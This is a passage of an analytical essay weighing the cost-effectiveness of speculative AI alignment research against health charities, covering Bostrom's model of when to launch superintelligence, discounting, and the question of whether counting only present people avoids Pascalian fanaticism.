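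Some funders also spread their money because they don't fully trust their own estimates. One of Reid's colleagues at Coefficient Giving sees some value in pairing its riskier policy and research grants with GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced ones, as a hedge between different views of how to do good. Reid thinks comparing the bars already accounts for this. He is right if the estimates behind the bars are sound, but those for speculative alignment research are so uncertain that a foundation has more reason than usual to hedge.

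A foundation can also fund a speculative project in stages. Suppose it pays $1 million for the first year and expects a 1-in-10 chance that the results will justify spending the other $9 million. The expected cost is then $1.9 million, and the chance of success the project needs to match the charity falls from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 108,000. This works only if the foundation can use the first year's results to identify a hopeless project without rejecting a good one, which is harder for a theory that might take a decade to show any use.

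## Counting what present people could gain from advanced AI

The comparisons so far counted the years of life people would lose in an AI catastrophe, about 40 each on average, but not what they might gain if AI works as intended. If advanced AI could cure diseases or slow ageing, some people alive today would die because it came too late. A count limited to living people has to include those deaths as well as the ones AI might cause. Otherwise it would favour never building advanced AI, even if the danger were tiny.

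Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to count both the gains and the risks, and it considers only people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

### Forty years or 1,400

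Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

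(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Someone with a constant yearly chance of death *m* can expect to live 1/*m* more years. If the death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and each year of life has quality *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

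*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If AI added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Nobody knows whether AI could extend life this much. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) describes the 1,400 years as hypothetical and without clinical evidence, and Bostrom says he chose the number somewhat arbitrarily. The threshold doesn't depend much on that number, since even 400 years would give 90%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. On Bostrom's figures, someone who agreed with Irving would expect 700 more years with an immediate launch and 40 without one.

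### What a one-point cut in risk is worth

Successful alignment research is worth much more on the same figures. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.4 years of life per person if people have 40 years to lose (0.01 × 40). If success brings 1,400 years, the same reduction is worth 14 years, or 35 times as much.

Most of that difference disappears if people care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate ρ and a constant death rate *m*, the expected number of discounted years is 1 ÷ (*m* + ρ). At a 3% discount rate, that is 18.2 years for someone with an ordinary lifespan and 32.6 years for someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

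| Discount rate | One-point cut, ordinary lifespan | One-point cut, 1,400 years | Ratio | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 years | 14 years | 35 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 3% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 7% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 26% |

At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth as much as this year, so most of the extra centuries barely matter. At that rate, someone who agreed with Irving about the risk would prefer never to launch AI, unless it also made life better.

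This discount rate covers only impatience. Bostrom accounts for the chance of dying separately, and the rate shouldn't include the return on investments, which is the basis of the government's 7% rate. People may reasonably refuse to discount their own later years at all. For them the 35-fold difference would remain, and unlimited lifespans would make the stakes unlimited too.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. For example, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In his middle case, doubling a person's discounted years makes their life only about 67% more valuable. This assumption lowers the 44% threshold to about 35%.

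Even without discounting, the extra centuries make the research and a health charity more valuable by roughly the same factor. A child saved from malaria this year could also be alive when AI arrives, and would gain the same centuries if the treatments reached her. The research therefore doesn't become 35 times better than the charity, and a $10 million project still needs about a 1-in-20,000 chance of success to match it. The research would have a bigger advantage if the treatments never reached poor countries. The government's test wouldn't change much either, because the value of a statistical life is based on what people pay for safety today, and very few of them expect to live to 1,400.

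### Jones on longer lives and acceptable risk

Jones (2023) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, assuming much smaller gains. He considered an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has some chance of killing everyone when society first uses it. He asked how much more risk people should accept if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

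| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk, same death rate | Highest acceptable risk, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the benefits of consumption level off, as in Growiec and Prettner's baseline. At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption from AI would therefore justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, or 30.4% if AI also halved the death rate. The benefits of longer life don't level off in this way. Jones says that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect how long people live.

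Most of the increase comes from halving the death rate. With his effective discount rate of 1%, cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of a life by a third, from 1 ÷ 0.02 to 1 ÷ 0.015, which alone would offset a 25% risk of losing everything.

Jones's figures still apply here, although he includes people born later. His results depend only on the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate, so they would be the same for a population with no births whose members discounted their own future at 1% a year.

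He also leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from AI by 5% or 10%. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause left people worse off because it postponed growth. The exceptions were when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by 10%. In 2025 Houlden found an error in his code for choosing the best length of pause, and the corrected results favour pausing in some cases where the original results didn't.

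### How long to wait

In a second model, Bostrom lets people choose when to launch. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die who could have lived for centuries. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to a starting risk of 50%, with no discounting.

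| Yearly cut in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 770 |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 910 |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 1,230 |
| 90% | 2 years | 1% | 1,330 |

In Bostrom's model, the best launch date is latest when research progresses at a moderate rate, and earlier when progress is very slow or very fast. With 1% progress, a year of research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die that year, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch. With 90% progress, almost all the risk is gone after two years, so there is little reason to wait longer.

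The result for slow progress depends heavily on the discount rate. At a 3% rate, launching with a 50% risk is worse than never launching, so the best delay in the 1% row rises from zero to about 29 years.

The model also overstates the harm of waiting. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. At 170,000 a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best delay with 10% progress would be about 20 years instead of nine. The right answer is between the two, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

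The assumed death rate matters even more at the lower risks that many experts expect. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's model only if research removes more than 37% of it a year. At today's actual death rate, the threshold would be 12%.

### Funding research without delaying AI

Bostrom's argument against long delays isn't an argument against safety research. In the table, average life expectancy rises with every increase in the speed of safety research, from 700 years to 1,330. Slow progress is a reason not to delay AI while waiting for that research, but people would still be better off if the research were faster.

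The two are easy to confuse because many proposals involve both. In the invented example, the foundation's speculative project saved about 49,000 people in expectation, roughly the number who die worldwide every seven hours. If AI would end nearly all of those deaths, a project that delayed it by much more than seven hours would do present people more harm than good.

Ten theorists working alongside the AI companies probably wouldn't delay advanced AI. A delay becomes likely if companies have to wait for the theory, or if using it means building systems more slowly. A method that companies could add to the systems they already plan to build therefore seems less likely to cause a delay.

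Research that would be useful in a short pause just before release does too. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then increasingly slow. In most of the cases he tries, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

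He also adds safety tests, which a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe would fail 20% of the time. These tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still help people decide whether to launch or wait. The work on heuristic explanations could be especially valuable if it produced a better test by then. It could help without solving alignment, as long as the test changed what companies did.

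Agendas that need decades look worse, unless AI is decades away anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades while safety work catches up, and accepts that this would mean giving up some benefits of AI. In the simple population described earlier, where everyone lives to 80, three-eighths of those alive today would die during a 30-year pause. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, a pause that removes all the risk makes present people better off only if the initial risk was above about 36%. At a 3% discount rate, the threshold is about 24%. Irving's 50% is above both thresholds and the 10% that the treaty proposal attributes to many experts is below both, though any risk would justify the pause if AI offered no benefits.

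Research can also make people less willing to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk at which it is best to launch doesn't depend on the initial risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If a breakthrough immediately halves it to 25%, the best delay drops from nine years to three, but the launch still carries a 19% risk of killing everyone. Average life expectancy rises from 910 to 1,065 years because fewer people die waiting. The breakthrough is therefore very good for people alive today but does much less for anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

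Real developers may be less careful than this imaginary planner. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even riskier gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce risk. A funder therefore has to consider whether companies would use a new technique to make a launch safer or to launch sooner.

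### Criticisms of Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers little besides their wellbeing. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

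A commenter made a similar point about the surgery analogy, in which the patient's wishes seemed to play no part. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision but still needs someone to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

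Another commenter described a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% an extra 1,400 years. In the first model, this is no worse than a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet most people would find it horrifying. The commenter thought the 97% chance that everyone dies was even worse, since the deal would at least leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, and had shown only that life expectancy rises when the risk is below that level. He added that deliberate killing might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the deal would leave people with very unequal lives.

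The average also doesn't show who benefits. Some readers doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a launch would still raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without any benefit to themselves.

Bostrom discusses differences between people but assumes that the benefits are widely shared. Old and sick people should then want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they are less likely to survive a delay. Poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off also favours launching sooner. He considers the opposing view that life beyond about 70 adds little, which would favour longer delays, but thinks it mostly reflects how unpleasant old age is now. In a study he cites of hospital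 patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

Several readers asked why living longer should depend on superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that advances in longevity medicine would make waiting less harmful. He calculates that if doctors were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, fewer people would die from a 50-year wait than from a ten-year wait now. But he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is, which makes launching superintelligence early look more necessary than it may be. A funder who wants more time for alignment research might therefore also consider funding research on ageing.

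Häggström worries that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it that way. He writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he told readers he doesn't endorse its moral view as the whole truth. But he spends several pages on how a pause could go wrong, from secret projects to a permanent ban, and far less space on what a pause might achieve beyond reducing the risk.

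The hardest objection to answer is that people alive today want more than long lives for themselves. They also want their children to grow up and the world to carry on after them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that someone who cares about others can partly make up for their own death by having children, but not if everyone dies. Bostrom's paper argues that concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for ageing parents, which favours speed. Bostrom accepted in the comments that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

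Even a modest wish to help future generations would make people wait much longer before launching advanced AI. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

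## Whether fanaticism enters only with the value of future generations

Giving future people a little weight would make people wait longer before launching advanced AI. It has a far larger effect on which long shots look worth funding, and this is where critics see fanaticism. If fanaticism arises only from counting future generations, a foundation that counts only the living can fund a project that will probably fail without worrying that it has fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

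### What philosophers mean by fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who has $2,000 and must choose between two charities. One would certainly use the money to save a person from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research almost certainly won't work, but if it does, it will make infinitely many happy lives possible. A donor who maximises expected value must choose the research even if its chance of working is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

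Infinite value makes the example vivid, but Wilkinson's definition doesn't need it. A theory is fanatical if, for every probability ε above zero and every finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that

a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use "recklessness" for nearly the same thing as fanaticism. They show that people who maximise expected value are reckless exactly when there is no upper limit on how good a prize can be. Without a limit, for any probability ε, however small, there is a prize more than 1/ε times as good as the sure thing, so these people prefer a chance ε of winning it. If there is a limit, a small enough chance of even the best prize is worse than a decent sure thing.

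Counting only people alive today sets such a limit, at least on the number of lives. Suppose the sure thing is saving 2,000 lives, which a health charity could do with the foundation's $10 million, and ε is 1 in 10 million. The gamble could save at most all 8.2 billion people, or 820 lives in expectation, so no available *V* is large enough to make it better than the sure thing.

Beckstead and Thomas open their paper with a dying person to whom God grants one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. To avoid this result, we must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better. They find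 both options also hard to accept.

If the prize is lives saved among people alive today, the world's population limits how large it can grow. Starting from 2,000 lives, the devil can multiply the prize by ten only six times, and the chance of success is still 99.4% after the sixth.

### The lowest odds worth accepting

If the number of lives at stake and the bar are fixed, each cost has a minimum acceptable probability. For the $10 million project, two of these minimums follow from the earlier break-even calculations. The last row of the table adds 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years and each lives to 100. The last column again assumes a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that everything after the research also goes right.

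| Standard | Lives at stake | Lowest acceptable cut in risk | Lowest acceptable chance that the research succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cost-benefit test | 340 million | 1 in 196 million | 1 in 980,000 |
| Matching a charity at $5,000 a life | 8.2 billion | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 20,500 |
| Matching the same charity, with future lives | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 5 trillion | 1 in 25 billion |

Counting future lives lowers the charity floor more than a millionfold, to 2 in 10¹³. No reviewer could tell whether a research agenda's chance of success is above or below 1 in 25 billion, so the test no longer rules anything out.

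The figure of 10¹⁶ is also a limit, so someone who stuck to it wouldn't be fanatical by Wilkinson's definition. But nothing requires them to stick to it. With the 10²⁴ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill prefer, the floor drops to 2 in 10²¹, and a more ambitious guess about space settlement would lower it further. The number of people alive today can't be revised in this way.

Discounting also keeps the floor from falling very far. If the population stays the same size, everyone lives to 80, and a government discounts at 7% a year, all later generations together add less than a fifth to the value of the people alive now. At 3% they add about two-fifths. The floor falls very far only if we count future people and give them nearly the same weight however distant in time they are.

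### Three kinds of bet

We can sort bets on preventing a catastrophe by what it takes to justify them.

| Kind of bet | Chance that the money prevents the catastrophe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | At least 1 in 100,000, and enough to pass on present stakes | Shulman and Thornley's package: 1 in 1,000 for $400 billion |
| Long shot for the living | Below 1 in 100,000, but still enough to pass on present stakes | The invented research project: 1 in 167,000 for $10 million |
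| Bet on the future | Too small to pass unless future lives count | Finding the remaining large asteroids: 1 in 300 billion for $1.2 billion |

The line at 1 in 100,000 is arbitrary. It is the highest probability in Wiblin's range for a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a presidential election, and plenty of sensible people volunteer. Beckstead and Thomas point out that there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities, so someone else could put the line at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

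Whether a project is worth funding for the sake of people alive today, or only if future generations count, can be calculated, but the answer depends on the standard of cost-effectiveness. A $10 million project with a 1-in-50-million chance of preventing the catastrophe would save about 160 living people in expectation. That passes the government's test, but a foundation that could save 2,000 people by giving the same money to a charity would need to count future lives to prefer the project. Lewis's 2018 estimate is similar. It implied that $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 1.3 in a million, which he thought small but not Pascalian. That was good value by the standards of rich countries' health care, but not by those of the best charities.

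Some bets on the future, such as the asteroid search, beat the charity only if the estimate of the future population is much larger than 10¹⁶. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the search would save about 33,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $36,000 each. A government would pay that, but the charity would save more people with the same money.

The foundation's project could be any of the three, since estimates of how much it would lower the risk ran from 1 in 460 to 1 in 5 billion. Two people with the same ethical views may disagree about whether the project is fanatical because they disagree about these odds.

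### Kent on the risk from a collider

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, did the same kind of calculation for a risk that people might create. The paper is about the Brookhaven collider, which Posner and Johnson also discussed. Some people feared that the collider could produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth.

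One team of physicists used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of this during the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, a limit they called safe. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. He was sure that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. One of the physicists, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's reasoning was sound, although the real risk is zero if current physics is right.

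Kent based his estimate of the risk people would accept on British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The same standard allows a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year of killing everyone alive. Kent then included future generations. If 10 billion people live on Earth at a time for the next billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many, so the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² a year.

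Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ may seem fanatical even though he counted only the living, but it reflects waste rules that are much stricter than a cost-benefit test. A yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ kills 0.000006 people a year in expectation. Even if we value everyone's life at the American figure of $14.2 million, removing that risk would be worth only about $85 a year. Including 10¹⁷ future lives would raise that to about $1.4 billion a year. A laboratory that counted only the living could therefore reasonably stop looking for dangers at some point, while one that counted everyone who might ever live would have reason to keep looking for less and less likely ones.

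Counting future lives also makes the possible benefits larger. Kent accepted that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves or makes possible a vast number of later lives, and that even a small chance of this could offset a small chance of disaster. Nobody can compare one chance of 10⁻¹⁸ with another, so the decision about the collider would depend on two unsupported guesses.

### The argument that future lives are to blame

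In a 2015 forum post, Wiblin complained that people dismissed AI safety research as Pascal's mugging without asking what odds its supporters had in mind. He described someone who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work would solve the alignment problem. This person thinks a team of five, working on it for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points. The team then has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 per member. The calculation doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

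Wiblin said it was reasonable to find these numbers much too optimistic. They also depend on five people enlarging the field by 20%. In a field of 500, five people would enlarge it by 1%, and the same proportions would give them about a 1 in 67,000 chance of preventing disaster. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, that still saves about 120,000 living people in expectation. Five 40-year careers at $300,000 a year would cost $60 million, and a charity could save about 12,000 people with that money.

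Some readers replied that the arguments they usually heard for this work did rely on enormous numbers of future people. One cited a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, which described him weighing tiny reductions in risk against trillions of digital minds. That was a fair complaint about how people had presented the case, but it doesn't affect the calculation above.

Shulman and Thornley draw the same distinction for governments. They argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would go far beyond what voters would accept. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a slight risk, or build underground colonies whose residents spend their whole lives inside, training to rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks.

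A calculation supports the view that fanaticism enters only with the value of future generations. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. At $14.2 million a life, the reduction is worth about $116 million if we count only people alive today. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, it is worth $142 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley also think that governments would lose little by leaving future generations out. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save people alive today at a reasonable cost, and later measures tend to remove less risk than earlier ones. This is plausible for pandemics, where they can name the measures and what each one does. It is more of a guess for alignment, because nobody knows whether the research that eventually works will have looked worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

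They particularly object to counting future lives and then applying a standard meant for present ones. Their example is Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. The Lifeboat Foundation, which Matheny advised, reported his result as about $2.50 per year of life saved. This looks extremely cheap compared with the $100,000 a year that Shulman and Thornley use for present lives.

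But the $100,000 is roughly what people will pay for their own health. A government that applied this standard to future lives would also have to fund projects 40,000 times less cost-effective than Matheny's, and Shulman and Thornley think most citizens would find the total cost unacceptable. Someone who wants to count future lives should compare asteroid defence with other ways of helping future people, which may be just as cheap.

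Ord disagreed with the overshoot argument in his comments on their draft. He pointed out that most people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but don't conclude that governments should demand vast sacrifices for foreigners. A longtermist can likewise value people equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may ask of its citizens. Ord added that many other moral views treat extinction as especially bad. For example, someone might be appalled at being in the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 others, and this feeling doesn't get stronger when estimates of future lives rise.

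His own proposals were also modest. He wanted the world to start by spending more on preventing existential catastrophe than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps to aim for 1% of world output in the long term. For the United States, 1% of output would be about $310 billion a year. That is nearly eight times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but hardly an extreme sacrifice.

Thornley replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the huge number of future lives. He agreed that other versions, such as those based on Ord's more moderate reasons, don't overshoot, but said they give governments no way to decide how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. Ord is right that longtermists needn't be fanatics, but the limits he describes come from the rest of their ethics, and anyone who simply adds up future lives will exceed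 them.

### Small odds on present stakes

A cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today can still favor projects that are very unlikely to succeed, because halving the probability of success only halves the expected benefit, however small the probability already is. If a government funded the $10 million project at the lowest probability that passes the test, it would be paying for a 1-in-196-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Many people would call that a Pascal's mugging.

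The minimum probability that justifies a bet is also lower for cheaper bets. Suppose a mugger threatens to kill everyone alive unless he gets $10. A charity could use the $10 to save about 0.002 of a life, so a donor who compares expected lives saved should pay if there is more than a 1-in-4-trillion chance that paying prevents the massacre. Most of us would refuse without estimating the odds. The limit on lives only stops the mugger from answering our doubts by threatening more people.

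So something other than the odds must make a bet feel like a mugging. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two strangers who want his pocket change. One promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. The other is a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, he would refuse the magician and pay the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but unlike magic, it wouldn't contradict what we believe about how the world works.

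Kaczmarek therefore proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, which are those that could happen only if the world were a way they scarcely believe it is. An event that is merely improbable isn't outlandish. By this standard, most speculative alignment research is closer to the warlord's offer, because mathematicians sometimes find useful theories, companies sometimes adopt them, and many AI researchers give a catastrophe a chance of several per cent. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe as far-fetched as magic could still ignore the research, and Kaczmarek's rule gives others no way to change their mind.

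A 2026 forum post about a stranger who offers to save everyone from hell started an argument about whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. Its author denied that a high chance of doom is enough to justify a project. But he or she thought most readers had a reasonable chance of making a difference, because only about four acquaintances separate them from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

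One reader asked whether voting or looking for a breakthrough in cancer treatment is also a Pascal's mugging. Another thought that neither comparison worked. Cancer researchers make useful advances every year and can tell when they have succeeded, which is much harder in AI safety. Someone else pointed out that a vote has some influence even if it doesn't decide the election, because politicians pay attention to the margin. A mathematical agenda may have no such partial benefit, since a theory of alignment that is nine-tenths finished might not prevent any catastrophes.

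Several readers also distinguished between what a person should do and what a society should do. A government can probably lower a high risk if it tries, so the size of the risk is a good reason for the government to act. The post's author agreed.

The most useful reply was to imagine the stranger making his offer to an enormous number of people. If each of them refuses because their own chance of helping is tiny, everyone may go to hell, even though they could have prevented it together by each giving up a little. A small chance of helping isn't a good reason to refuse if many such actions together have a large chance.

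We generously assume that the effects of separate projects add up. If every $10 million project only just matches the charity, lowering the risk by one percentage point takes about 41,000 projects and costs $410 billion. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about the same, so a rich country could afford it. If every project only just passes the government's test, the same reduction costs nearly $20 trillion. If every project is at the floor with 10¹⁶ future lives, spending the world's entire annual output would lower the risk by about 2 in a million.

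The reply therefore works for projects at least as good as the charity but doesn't help bets on the future. To identify a mugging, it seems better to ask whether a funder can imagine an affordable number of similar projects making a noticeable difference than to set any particular probability. If the funder can't, the case for each project rests entirely on the size of the prize.

Some philosophers would instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Beckstead and Thomas explain that the usual version fails because we can divide any outcome into finer ones that each fall below the threshold. Tarsney (2026) argues that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to tiny chances of enormous gains or losses, as long as they avoid the extremes.

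### If the living could live for millions of years

If there is no limit to what each living person can gain, there is no limit on the prize. Wilkinson lists person-affecting views among those that can lead to fanaticism, because an outcome could be better without limit for people who already exist. The devil's bargain works the same way, since it offers an ever longer life to one dying person and involves no future generations.

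The 1,400-year lifespans in Bostrom's model make the prize only 35 times as large. For the prize to equal 10¹⁶ ordinary lives, people alive today would have to gain an average of about 50 million years each. Their yearly chance of dying from any cause, including accidents and wars, would have to be around 1 in 50 million, compared with about 1 in 1,400 in Bostrom's model.

Still, nobody can prove that such lives are impossible, so a determined expected-value maximiser would have to give them some probability. Discounting brings the limit back, since even living forever is worth only about 33 years of life now to someone who discounts their own future by 3% a year. People who refuse to discount could instead hold, as the philosopher Bernard Williams argued, that extra years eventually stop making a life much better. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of this, and think it even less plausible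 that extra years of suffering stop making a life worse. If they are right, a mugger could keep raising the stakes by threatening living people with longer and longer torment, even against someone who gives no weight to future generations.
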